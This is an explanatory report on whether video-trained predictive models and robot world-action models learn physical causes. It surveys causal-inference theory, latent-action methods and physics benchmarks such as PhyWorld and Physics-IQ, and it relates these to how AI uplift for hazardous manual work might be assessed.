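# Do video-trained predictive models learn physical causes, and could that help dangerous capabilities?

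## What are video-trained predictive models, and what is the worry about them?

A video-trained predictive model ("video model" from here on) is a machine-learning system that learns by predicting hidden parts of recorded video, most often the part that comes next. The recording supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the clips with weights, forces or causes. Developers can therefore train on hundreds of millions of clips of traffic, weather, people talking and hands using tools. Some video models produce new footage, while others produce only arrays of numbers for other software to use.

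Robotics laboratories now turn both kinds of model into controllers for machines, which raises a safety question. A model that correctly predicts how things behave when someone pours, grips or assembles them contains information useful for manual work. Some manual work is hazardous, including certain laboratory procedures and the assembly of weapons, and written tests do not measure whether someone can do it.

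### Learning to predict pixels

The chip maker NVIDIA describes its model Cosmos-Predict2.5 in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). To train the model, NVIDIA cut 35 million hours of footage into more than 6 billion clips and kept about 4% of them, roughly 200 million.

A separate network first squeezes a clip of 93 frames, just under six seconds, into a smaller block of numbers that a decoder can turn back into frames. Call that block $x$. The training program draws a block of random noise of the same size, $\epsilon$, picks a mixing level $t$ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

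$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the blend $x_t$ is the intact clip $x$, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise $\epsilon$. The network receives the blend, the mixing level $t$ and a written caption, and predicts the difference $v = \epsilon - x$, called the velocity. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of this prediction. The velocity is enough to recover the clip from the blend, because $x = x_t - t\,v$. For example, if one number in the clip is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25, then the blend is 0.5 and the velocity is −1.2, and 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 gives back 0.8.

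The network cannot work this out from the 0.5 alone, so it also has to use the surrounding numbers and the caption. When the noise is light, neighbouring parts of the picture are almost enough to determine the answer, so NVIDIA's engineers skewed training towards heavy noise. Under heavy noise, the network has to rely mostly on what scenes of that kind usually look like and what usually happens in them.

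To turn noise removal into forecasting, the program leaves the first one or five frames of a 93-frame clip clean, adds noise only to the rest, and counts errors only on the noisy frames. After training, a user can supply a photograph as the first frame. The program fills the remaining frames with pure noise, which the network removes in stages to produce a continuation. Different starting noise gives a different continuation.

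*Cosmos 3* (2026) presents NVIDIA's larger successor, which keeps this recipe, trains on 347.7 million video clips, and adds sound and robot actions. The first report in the series, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), describes an older alternative that splits video into a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts each token from the ones before it, as a language model does with words. Both methods produce a video generator, which is a video model that outputs visible frames.

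This objective has no term for mass, friction or force. The error measures distance from a recording, so physics matters only as far as it helps to reduce that distance. NVIDIA's engineers did tilt the data towards physics by removing cartoons and video games and adding clips of shattering glass, colliding balls and flowing water. But in a later round of training they rewarded the model for videos that another AI model scored highly on match to the caption, quality of motion and quality of image. A video can score well on all three even if a ball bounces slightly wrong. Researchers therefore have to test whether such training produces physical knowledge, since they can't infer it from the training method.

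### Learning to predict a summary

A latent prediction model is also trained with part of each video hidden, but it predicts an internal numerical summary of the missing part instead of its pixels. Meta trained the best-known example, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of internet video (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, *V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

The program cuts a clip into small blocks, each covering 16 by 16 pixels over two frames, and removes some of them. One network, the encoder, turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers. Another, the predictor, takes those lists and markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the lists for the missing blocks. The program runs the complete clip through a second copy of the encoder to get the correct lists, then measures how far the predictions are from them.

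If the encoder gave the same list for every block of every video, the predictor would always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. Assran and colleagues guard against this by making the second copy a slowly moving average of the encoder's past versions and never adjusting that copy directly to reduce the error.

The argument for predicting summaries instead of pixels is that a summary can leave out unpredictable detail. A pixel-predicting model is penalized for every misplaced blade of grass in a field, though nobody could predict each blade's position. A summary can omit the grass and keep the path of a ball rolling across it. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) draws a similar contrast between generators, which are designed first for photorealism, and latent prediction models, which are designed first for useful internal representations. But a summary can also omit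 a detail that matters, and the training signal alone does not distinguish it from an irrelevant one. Meta has since released V-JEPA 2.1, which, according to *JEPA Guided Diffusion* (2026), changes the supervision so that the summaries better preserve where and when things happen.

V-JEPA 2 cannot control a robot by itself, so Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The new predictor takes the summary of the current frame, the position of the robot's arm and a candidate command, and predicts the summary of the next frame. The robot can then use the predictor to compare commands and carry out those predicted to bring the scene closest to a goal picture.

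### From prediction to action

Two other families of model are used for the same tasks as video models, and a third builds on video models. The table shows how they differ.

| Type | Takes in | Puts out | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Text, often with one or more opening frames | Video frames | Error in removing noise from recorded clips, or in predicting the next video token |
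| Latent prediction model | A clip with parts missing | Numerical summaries of the missing parts | Distance between predicted and actual summaries |
| Vision-language model (VLM) | Images or video, and text | Text | Error in predicting the next piece of text |
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Camera images and an instruction | Robot commands | Error in reproducing commands from recorded robot demonstrations |
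| World-action model (WAM) | Camera images, an instruction, usually the robot's own joint positions | Robot commands, usually with predicted video | Error in predicting future video and robot commands together |

A VLM learns about the physical world mainly through what people have written about pictures. In the VLM part of *Cosmos 3*, 18.8 million of the 22 million pre-training samples pair a still image with text, and about one million pair text with video. A VLA starts from a VLM and learns to output movements. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) describes a widely used VLA called OpenVLA. OpenVLA takes the current camera image and an instruction as input, with no memory of earlier images, and produces seven tokens that decode into a seven-number command for a robot arm.

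*VLANeXt Family* (2026) describes WAMs as replacing the VLM with a pretrained video generator as the foundation. NVIDIA's DreamZero popularized the name. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, where zero-shot means attempted without training on that particular task. DreamZero takes in the camera images so far, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, and removes noise from future video and future commands at the same time. Mathematically, this is the product of two predictions, one of what the next moments will look like and one of which commands would make them look that way. After each short burst of movement, the program replaces the imagined frames with real ones from the camera so that errors do not accumulate. Ye and colleagues argue that image-and-text training teaches a robot what to do but not how to move, and that video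 can teach it how to move.

WAMs differ in how much they rely on the predicted future. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) sorts them into four designs. Some generate a video first and then derive commands from it. Some read the video network's internal activity without finishing the video. Some, like DreamZero, produce the video and the commands together. The rest predict video only as a training exercise and can discard that part before the robot moves. Zhang and colleagues note that when a controller reads internal activity, it is hard to tell whether it uses real information about the future or just features that correlate with the task. A robot's success is therefore weaker evidence of physical understanding than it looks.

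The training footage is also relevant to the worry, because some of it records manual skill in a way that no text corpus does. WAM developers increasingly use egocentric video, recorded from the viewpoint of the person doing a task, which *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) surveys. *Cosmos 3* uses 61,300 hours of action data, of which 41,300 show human hands at work, filmed from the head and annotated with the position of each finger joint.

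*Cosmos 3* also shows that these labels now overlap. The same network can serve as a VLM, a video generator or a WAM, depending on which parts of its input are clean and which are noise.

Oh (2026) complains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) find meanings that range from a learned rule for predicting the next state from the current state and an action to general simulators that support causal reasoning. Here, a world model is a model that predicts how a scene will change, often given an action. The term describes what a model is meant to do, so a world model may still predict badly.

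### Knowledge, skill and uplift

Physical knowledge means whatever lets a model correctly predict how objects and materials behave, whether or not the model stores it as equations. A camera supplies only part of the evidence for this knowledge. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and points of contact uncertain.

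Causal knowledge is narrower. It covers what would change if someone did something, or if something had been different, beyond what usually occurs together. Oh sets out the standard three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association (what does seeing X tell me about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if I do X?) and counterfactuals (was it X that caused Y?). Intervening means setting a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. NVIDIA's engineers write in *Cosmos 3* that training on video alone teaches a model to extend likely motion without exposing it to interventions, so they added data with recorded actions.

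Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down, such as sensing when a screw is about to strip. It matters here because written instructions mostly leave it out, while video may capture some of it.

In this report, uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. Organisations use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, that the UK's AI Safety Institute had in mind the help a bad actor might get with a harmful task, and that OpenAI has used the term for differences between versions of a model. Uplift as defined here depends on those other resources, which change over time. The comparison group usually has the internet and no AI, but *STREAM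 (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now build AI into their results, so this group may be getting some help from AI too.

A text-only evaluation consists of written questions and answers, with no physical tasks. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, distinguish knowledge-based uplift, which such tests can detect, from what they call real uplift, a gain in what an untrained person can do in the laboratory. They consider the gap between describing a dangerous project and carrying it out to be large, especially for people without relevant expertise.

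### Four claims

The worry about video models is that they might narrow that gap. This worry rests on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The rest of this report covers only published findings, in general terms. It omits procedures, materials and designs for hazardous work, as well as any indication of which parts of that work are hardest.

1. The model learns physical causes. Lifelike footage is poor evidence for this, since a model could produce it by recalling how similar scenes looked. Better evidence comes from experiments that change one thing in a scene and check whether the prediction changes as it should, and from studies that look for physical quantities in the model's internal states.

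2. Someone can draw that knowledge out as advice or action. A latent prediction model may hold it in numbers that no person can read, and a generated clip can show a hand tightening a lid without conveying how hard to turn. The relevant evidence is robots attempting unfamiliar tasks and people following a model's guidance. In both cases the result has to be physical: for Gao and colleagues a task is complete when the objects have changed as required, however plausible the plan was.

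3. The knowledge applies to hazardous tasks. Picking up cups and folding towels is a long way from the work that causes concern, and researchers cannot responsibly test the real thing. They use harmless stand-ins, as Romero-Severson and colleagues did with a routine laboratory procedure, and everything then depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the task it stands for. Direct evidence is bound to stay thin.

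4. It adds to what people and other AI systems can already do. Only a comparison can settle this, ideally a trial that assigns people at random to work with or without the model. For a video model the fair baseline includes ordinary tutorial videos and a good VLM, since much of what the model learned from is already online for anyone to watch. The answer will also differ between users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) expects well-resourced groups to gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.

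A model could be dangerous in practice without learning physical causes, since a robot that only repeats familiar motions could still do a familiar hazardous job. Causal knowledge starts to matter when conditions differ from the recordings, such as when a part does not fit, a liquid is thicker than usual, or someone has to work out why a step went wrong. It therefore helps to know which stage of a task a study tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that evaluators measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. It also warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks with those from laboratory work.

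## Can watching video teach a model what causes what?

A model that predicts recorded video well has learned which things usually go together. Its good predictions cannot show whether it has also learned what would happen if someone intervened.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the three rungs of Pearl's ladder with medicine. Association, written $P(y \mid x)$, covers what a symptom tells us about a disease. Intervention, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, covers whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and the "do" disconnects $x$ from whatever normally determines it. Counterfactuals, written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, cover whether the aspirin stopped the headache. This last expression is the probability that $y$ would have happened if $x$ had, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually happened.

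A hypothetical boiler has a switch, an indicator lamp and a steam outlet. The switch is on half the time. The lamp matches the switch with probability 0.95 (lit when it is on, dark when it is off), and the steam matches it with probability 0.9. The lamp does not affect the steam, and its faults are independent of the boiler's. A camera films the lamp and the outlet, but not the switch.

Since the switch is on half the time, a lit lamp means that it is on with probability 0.95. So:

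$$P(\text{steam} \mid \text{lamp seen lit}) = 0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$$

Now someone wires the lamp to a battery, so that it stays lit whatever the switch does. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the general rule for such cases. Write the probability of the whole scene as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, then delete the factor for the variable that someone has set. Here the product is $P(\text{switch}) \, P(\text{lamp} \mid \text{switch}) \, P(\text{steam} \mid \text{switch})$. Deleting the middle factor leaves the switch on half the time, as before:

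$$P(\text{steam} \mid do(\text{lamp on})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.50$$

A video model that predicts an 86% chance of steam when the lamp is lit fits this footage perfectly. But when someone lights the lamp to test the bulb, the chance of steam is only 50%, so the model's prediction is 36 percentage points too high. More footage would only make its estimate of 0.86 more precise.

The footage can't reveal the mistake, because a different machine could have produced the same footage. Suppose a sensor that detects the lamp's light controls the switch. The lamp is lit half the time, the switch matches the lamp with probability 0.95, and the steam matches the switch with probability 0.9. Every combination of lamp, switch and steam is exactly as common as before, so even filming the switch wouldn't help tell the two machines apart. But forcing the lamp on now produces steam with probability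 0.86.

In 2022 Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it, observational data from almost any causal system don't fully determine what an intervention would do or what would have happened had something been different.

Video has an advantage over a table of frequencies because it shows the order of events. If the switch visibly moves before the lamp lights, we can rule out the light-sensor machine. But order cannot rule out a common cause that is off camera. If that cause lights the lamp at once and produces the steam a minute later, the lamp predicts the steam without producing it.

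The theorem also concerns what data can establish without further assumptions, and a trained network always has some. A model that has seen millions of other lamps that boil nothing might guess correctly about this one. A video model can therefore learn the right cause, but its accuracy on recordings is not evidence that it has. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) concludes that scaling up world models requires interventions as well as more clips.

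Answering counterfactual questions requires knowing still more. For example, one boiler might have faulty wiring that reverses its switch 10% of the time. Another might have a leak, so that it obeys its switch 80% of the time, lets in steam from elsewhere 10% of the time whatever the switch does, and is dead the remaining 10%. Both give steam with probability 0.9 when someone sets the switch on and 0.1 when someone sets it off, so no number of separate trials with the switch would tell them apart. But if the switch is on and steam is coming out, having it off instead would certainly have prevented the steam in the boiler with faulty wiring, while the probability for the leaky boiler is only 8 in 9. Troubleshooting often depends on such questions, since it means working out what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

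### People in videos do things

The obvious reply is that training footage is full of people pushing, pouring, cutting and unscrewing things. Each act is an intervention, and the camera records what follows. If someone removes the bulb from the boiler's lamp on camera and the steam keeps coming, the footage is direct evidence that the lamp doesn't cause the steam. A large video collection includes many such accidents and experiments.

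But people act for reasons that video doesn't always show. For example, they twist a lid harder when it feels stuck, and stuck lids are less likely to come off. Hard twists can therefore fail more often than gentle ones in the footage, even though twisting harder helps. The stuck lid is a confounder, something that influences both the action and the outcome. To remove its effect, a model would have to compare hard and gentle twists on equally stuck lids, but the video may not show which lids those are.

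Footage also often fails to show what action caused an event, as *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) observes. When a video shows a hand closing on a handle and the door opening, the viewer has to infer how hard the person pulled and in which direction.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot world model on about 44,000 hours of egocentric video. Training the model only to predict the next frames transferred some physical knowledge, and its predictions for unfamiliar objects became more plausible. However, it responded less well to a robot's commands than a model that also received stand-ins for the actions the video didn't record. This suggests that passive footage taught the model something about how objects move, but less about what follows from a particular command.

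### When a robot's log counts as an experiment

A robot's log does record its commands. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, work out when such a log supports causal conclusions. Let $h$ be everything recorded before a moment, $a$ the next action and $s'$ the state that follows. They prove that

$$p(s' \mid h, a) = p(s' \mid h, do(a))$$

under some technical conditions and two substantive ones. Whoever chose the action must have used no information about the outcome that is missing from $h$. And every action under consideration must have had some chance of being taken in that situation.

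The equation can hold even when important physics is invisible. If a controller doesn't know how much each box weighs and varies its force randomly, the log still gives the correct average effect of each push, because heavy and light boxes received the same mix of pushes. The equation can fail when a human operator has felt a box's weight and pushes accordingly, because the weight then affects both the push and the result but isn't in the log. Yang and colleagues list possible remedies, including random exploration and recording the operator's extra information.

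The need for variety is just as hard to meet. Recordings of an expert who always acts correctly don't show what a mistake would have caused. Gao, Liang and colleagues report that robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations, and that models trained on them often fail to respond to actions an expert wouldn't have taken. Goal-directed behaviour can also make it harder for a model to recover the state of the scene. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) tests a kind of latent prediction model on a simulated arm. The model could recover the arm's true state from data in which the arm wandered evenly in all directions, but not from data in which the arm pursued goals, because those movements covered too little of its range.

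World-action models, which predict future video and robot commands together, have the same problem. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, compares a controller that copies recorded actions directly with one that first predicts the future and then predicts an action to match. With unlimited data and perfect training, both converge on the demonstrator's behaviour. The intermediate prediction adds no causal information that the demonstrations lacked, but it can help when data are limited, so the result is compatible with robots gaining a good deal from video.

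To go beyond imitation, a controller has to predict what each candidate command would lead to and compare the predictions, as the robot version of V-JEPA 2 does. Recordings may not be enough to make those predictions accurate. Yu constructs a set of environments with two possible actions in which any learner limited to recordings, however many it has, must choose badly in at least one environment. After a single informative trial of an action, a learner can choose perfectly in all of them.

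### Inferring actions that nobody recorded

Most video has no log of the actions taken, so developers try to infer them. A latent action is a short list of numbers that stands in for whatever was done between two frames. One network takes both frames and produces the list. Another receives only the earlier frame and the list, and must reconstruct the later frame. The list is too short to hold the whole picture, which pushes the networks to store only what changed. Developers can then use a small set of recordings with real commands to link the lists to a robot's movements. DreamDojo used these lists in place of missing actions.

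The procedure does not distinguish a change that someone made from one that merely happened. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified version in which every relation is linear and the next frame is the current frame plus the effects of the action and of everything else. Training then amounts to principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which data vary most. The method recovers the actions without labels if nothing else changes the scene, but if other things move more than the actor does, it records those movements instead.

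Real systems show a related fault. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, took pairs of robot clips with identical motion but different robot bodies. They inferred a latent action from the first frame of one clip and the next frame of the other, then asked the model to continue the first clip. A latent action that held only the motion would have produced the original robot. The prediction instead resembled the swapped-in frame, so the latent action had also carried part of that frame's content. The prediction's match to the correct frame was 7.3 decibels below the model's normal performance, while its match to the swapped-in frame was only 1.9 decibels below.

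This is a serious weakness for learning what causes what. A latent action comes partly from the frame it is supposed to explain, so it describes the outcome as much as the action. Suppose the boiler's lamp and steam come on between the same two frames. The model may then encode both changes in one list of numbers, in which case a user who later requests "the action that lights the lamp" will get steam as well.

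Confounding also remains a problem. Lee and colleagues assume in their analysis that actions do not depend on outside factors such as the background. People in ordinary footage break that assumption whenever they react to something, as when a cook moves a pan because of smoke. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues find that when the scene predicts the action, the method also learns less about the action. They recommend data with more random behaviour, which is close to recommending experiments.

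Developers have partial remedies. Both analyses find that adding a few true action labels makes the lists correspond more closely to real actions. *Joint-Aligned Latent Action* (2026) applies a similar idea to human hands, combining 5 million laboratory samples with precise hand tracking and 2.5 million everyday clips without it. Developers can also check whether an inferred action works in other videos. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), the researchers infer an action from one video, such as a man moving left, apply it to an unrelated video, infer it again from the result and apply it back to the original. A small final error shows that the movement carries over between scenes, but the movement and its supposed effect could still share a hidden cause.

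### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

Another argument is that if an agent copes with every situation it meets, perhaps it must have understood the causes, however it was trained.

Richens and Everitt prove a version of this for an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone may intervene on any variable in the environment, including ones the agent can't observe, and the agent learns which intervention took place. The proof assumes that the decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the payoff, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

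Suppose the agent can buy a ticket for 70 cents that pays a dollar if the boiler steams. When the lamp is lit during normal operation, the ticket is worth 86 cents, so the agent should buy it. If the agent learns that someone has wired the lamp on, it should still buy the ticket if a light sensor works the switch, but not if the boiler is ordinary, because the ticket is then worth only 50 cents. The recordings of the two machines are identical, so an agent that decides correctly in both cases must have information that the recordings lack.

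An experimenter can read out that information by offering the agent mixtures of interventions. If the experimenter forces the switch on with probability $q$ and off otherwise, the chance of steam is $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$. This reaches 0.7 at $q = 0.75$, where a perfect agent starts buying. Each tipping point gives an equation about the environment's probabilities. With enough mixtures, the experimenter can solve for the complete causal structure of everything that influences the payoff.

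The theorem holds for almost all decision problems of this type, provided the agent does well under every mixture of interventions that set or shift individual variables. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, the recovered model contains proportional errors and may omit weak causal links. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as robots.

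An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections. The first is that real agents must detect changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent is told about each intervention. This is a weak objection to the theorem because advance notice makes the task easier, and Richens and Everitt point out that knowledge needed even with notice is also needed without it. It does show how far the set-up is from any actual robot. The second objection is that the theorem covers only behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but this doesn't show that the agent contains such a model as a distinct part or uses it. That seems correct, and it limits what "world model" can mean here.

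A later result replaces changes in the environment with variety in goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, which appeared at a conference as *General agents need world models*, consider an agent in a world with finitely many states, all visible to it. The rules of this world never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent pursues goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with error

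$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.14 when $n$ is 51. When $n$ is 5, the bound is 0.5, which is no constraint. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals cover only the next step needs no such model. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed some goals completely. Those agents had trained on experience from random actions, which recorded video mostly lacks.

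This theorem requires less causal knowledge than the one about interventions. An agent that can only press the boiler's switch could achieve every goal involving light and steam without learning whether the lamp helps to make the steam. Its ignorance would show only when someone changed the bulb. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) reaches similar conclusions for agents that do well on average instead of on every goal, and specifies what the recovered probabilities reveal about causes. They describe interventions only if choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside, and even a perfect set of them generally can't answer counterfactual questions. Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of their world, as any robot with a camera does. Good performance requires such an agent to remember and to predict what it will observe, but no longer requires it to identify the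 world's hidden workings, since different workings can produce the same observations.

None of this shows that a particular video model has causal knowledge. The theorems don't apply directly to a video generator, because it makes no decisions and pursues no goals. A robot controller built on one is an agent, but to use the theorems someone would have to show that it performs well across a very wide range of interventions or long sequences of goals. Success on new clips from familiar sources would not show this, though tests that alter one detail of a scene come closer. Failure would not prove that the agent lacks causal knowledge, because, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent may know how its world works and still plan badly.

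Richens and Everitt warn that training can reward an agent for robustness, which requires causal knowledge, even when its data don't determine the causal structure. The agent then cannot learn that structure and will not become robust. The theorems do support the forecast that if developers build robots that cope with almost any change in their surroundings, those robots will have acquired causal knowledge, whether from recorded commands, their own trial and error, or assumptions that happened to be right.

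## Do video models learn physical laws or copy how motion looks?

A video model that has learned a physical law, such as inertia, should still predict correctly when a scene falls outside the range of its training clips, for example when a ball moves faster than any in those clips. A model that has learned only how similar scenes looked should start to make errors there. This test requires knowing exactly what the training clips contained, and almost nobody knows that for the large commercial generators. One solution is to train small models on clips of an invented world.

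### Copying the nearest case

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), better known as PhyWorld, Kang, Yue and colleagues built a two-dimensional simulator with plain coloured shapes and trained video generators of several sizes on its clips. In the simplest clips, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed, two balls collide without losing energy, or a ball flies along a parabola. Each model receives the first three frames and generates the rest, and a program then measures the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

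Kang and colleagues distinguished three kinds of generalization, including in-distribution and out-of-distribution. In-distribution cases are new clips whose speeds and sizes lie within the training range. Scale helped with these cases. For constant motion, a larger model and a hundred times more clips (3 million instead of 30,000) cut the speed error from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 error measured in the simulator's own clips. Out-of-distribution cases have values outside the training range, and neither more data nor larger models made those predictions reliable.

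Combinatorial cases put familiar objects together in unfamiliar ways. The researchers tested these with scenes in which balls, bars and jars fall and collide. There were 70 possible sets of objects, and the researchers kept 10 out of training. When they trained a model on 6 sets, human viewers judged 67% of its clips for the unseen sets abnormal. Training on 60 sets reduced this to 10%.

When a model trained on balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 received the opening frames of a slower ball, it made the ball speed up. When the training clips also included mirror images, so that balls moved in both directions, some slow balls reversed direction. Kang and colleagues conclude from these out-of-distribution errors that the model was imitating the closest training case, even where that broke the law of inertia.

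They then tested which properties determine the training examples a model treats as similar to a new case. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares and showed it a blue ball, which turned into a blue square in the generated video. When they trained a model on slow red balls and fast blue balls and showed it a slow blue ball, the ball sped up and stayed blue. From such pairs they concluded that colour takes priority, followed by size, velocity and then shape. Colour comes first even though it is the only one of the four that has no effect on how a ball moves.

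When collisions in the training set surrounded the missing combinations of speeds on all sides, the same models predicted the missing cases nearly as well as any others, even when the gap was large. The clips used to train big commercial generators surround a great many everyday situations. Such a generator could get ordinary physics right by blending between cases it has seen, without learning anything it could extend to new ones. PhyWorld can't show whether this happens, since its models had seen only a few shapes on a blank screen.

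### Comparing generated video with real recordings

Motamed, Culp and colleagues, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested already trained video generators on real events instead. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of 66 staged experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, or a kettlebell landing on a pillow. They filmed each one twice from three angles. A generator receives either the opening of the recording, up to three seconds long, or only the last frame of it, usually with a written description that leaves out the outcome. It then produces the next five seconds.

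Since the camera never moves, a program can mark every part of the picture where something moved. The simplest of the four measures compares the marked area $M$ in the real and the generated clip:

$$\text{spatial overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

The other three measures account for when the movement happens, how much of it there is, and how far the pixels differ. Two real takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly, so Motamed and colleagues scaled the total score to give a second real take 100 points. On spatial overlap, two real takes score 0.678, while the highest-scoring generator, Google's VideoPoet, reached 0.204.

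The paper appeared at a 2026 conference, but the six generators it tested, two of them in two versions, date from 2023 and 2024. Their total physics scores ranged from 10.0 for OpenAI's first Sora to 29.5 for VideoPoet. To measure realism, the researchers showed an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pairs of real and generated clips and asked it to pick the generated one. It was right 77.3% of the time for VideoPoet but only 55.6% for Sora, not much better than guessing, so the most convincing generator had the worst physics score. The researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores overall, though with only eight data points they could easily have missed one.

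Part of this gap reflects a real difference between visual realism and physical accuracy. For a scene in which a burning match goes into water, Runway Gen 3 produced photorealistic frames in which a candle appears from nowhere and lights. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. Sora often cut to a new shot, against instructions, and Physics-IQ counts the resulting changes as wrong motion. Motamed and colleagues expected a version of Sora that kept the camera still to score much higher. The cuts probably don't explain the whole gap, since people who compared Sora and VideoPoet for physical plausibility preferred VideoPoet in 19 of 25 scenes.

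In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark with two of its creators and found other faults. Of the 198 test clips, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these and changed the scoring so that every clip counts equally. Among six generators, Wan 2.2 then dropped from first place to third, and clearer instructions removed much of the unwanted camera movement from Sora 2. Old and new scores are not comparable, so the rise from 29.5 to today's figures is not evidence of equally large progress.

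*K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, November 2026) reports that FLUX 3, the strongest video generator, scored 51.1 on the corrected version. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super scored 42.7 and Sora 2 scored 26.5. CogVideoX-5B, an open model from 2024, scores 31.8 on the same scale, so the best generators have improved, but they are still far from the agreement between two real takes.

O'Mahony and colleagues reached 55.0 by having a vision-language model do much of the physical prediction instead of the video model. The vision-language model predicts what will happen over the next five seconds and directs an image editor to draw the key moments. Wan 2.2, which scores 32.2 by itself, then fills in the motion between them. When the researchers took the key moments from the real recordings instead, a smaller version of Wan rose from 27.7 to as much as 67.4. These generators are evidently much better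 at connecting two known states than at predicting the next one. Even with correct key moments, they sometimes make a rolling ball curve. The 55.0 is a poor guide to what video training teaches, because much of the improvement came from the vision-language model.

### Which laws go wrong

A total score doesn't show which physical laws a video generator breaks, or whether it accounted for the one detail that decides the outcome. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem by having people rate 2,000 clips from eight generators separately on 13 physical laws, from 1 (fully implausible) to 5 (fully plausible). The study recruited 459 raters and excluded nearly a quarter of them for careless answers. A benchmark named FlipTest examines the second problem.

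No generator averaged more than 3.3 overall. The generators did best on shadows and reflections, averaging 3.24, followed by fluids at 3.08 and solid bodies at 2.79. Among the solid-body laws, they scored lowest on momentum and collision, both at about 2.7, and did better on falling and coasting. *Physics IQ Benchmark*, the project page for Physics-IQ, reports a similar split for the older generators, which tended to do better on fluids than on solid mechanics.

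These ratings measure something easier than prediction, because Lin and colleagues wrote the expected outcome into each request. An older benchmark might ask for a ball rolling across a table, while Lin and colleagues also specify that it reaches the edge and falls off. The generators had trouble with collisions even though the requests described how they should end.

Human ratings are slow and costly, so many benchmarks, including PhyWorldBench, use an AI model as the judge. O'Mahony and colleagues list PhyWorldBench among the benchmarks that found failures across a broad range of phenomena, but Lin and colleagues note that its scores come from a closed commercial model whose behaviour can change without notice. Lin and colleagues also checked several AI judges against their own human raters. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 scored clips 14.5% too high and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them 6.3% too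 low. When Claude had to write out its reasoning first, its scores were 34.3% too high.

Averages also make an AI judge look more accurate than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In some of the worst cases Lin and colleagues show, human raters gave a tumbling frisbee 1 out of 5 for gravity while Gemini gave it 5, and raters gave two colliding steel balls 4.7 while Gemini gave them 1. A small judge that the researchers trained on human ratings matched the raters much more closely, with an average bias of 3.3% against Gemini's 16.6%, but they tested it on clips from only one generator. A modest difference between two video models' scores could easily come from the AI judge's errors.

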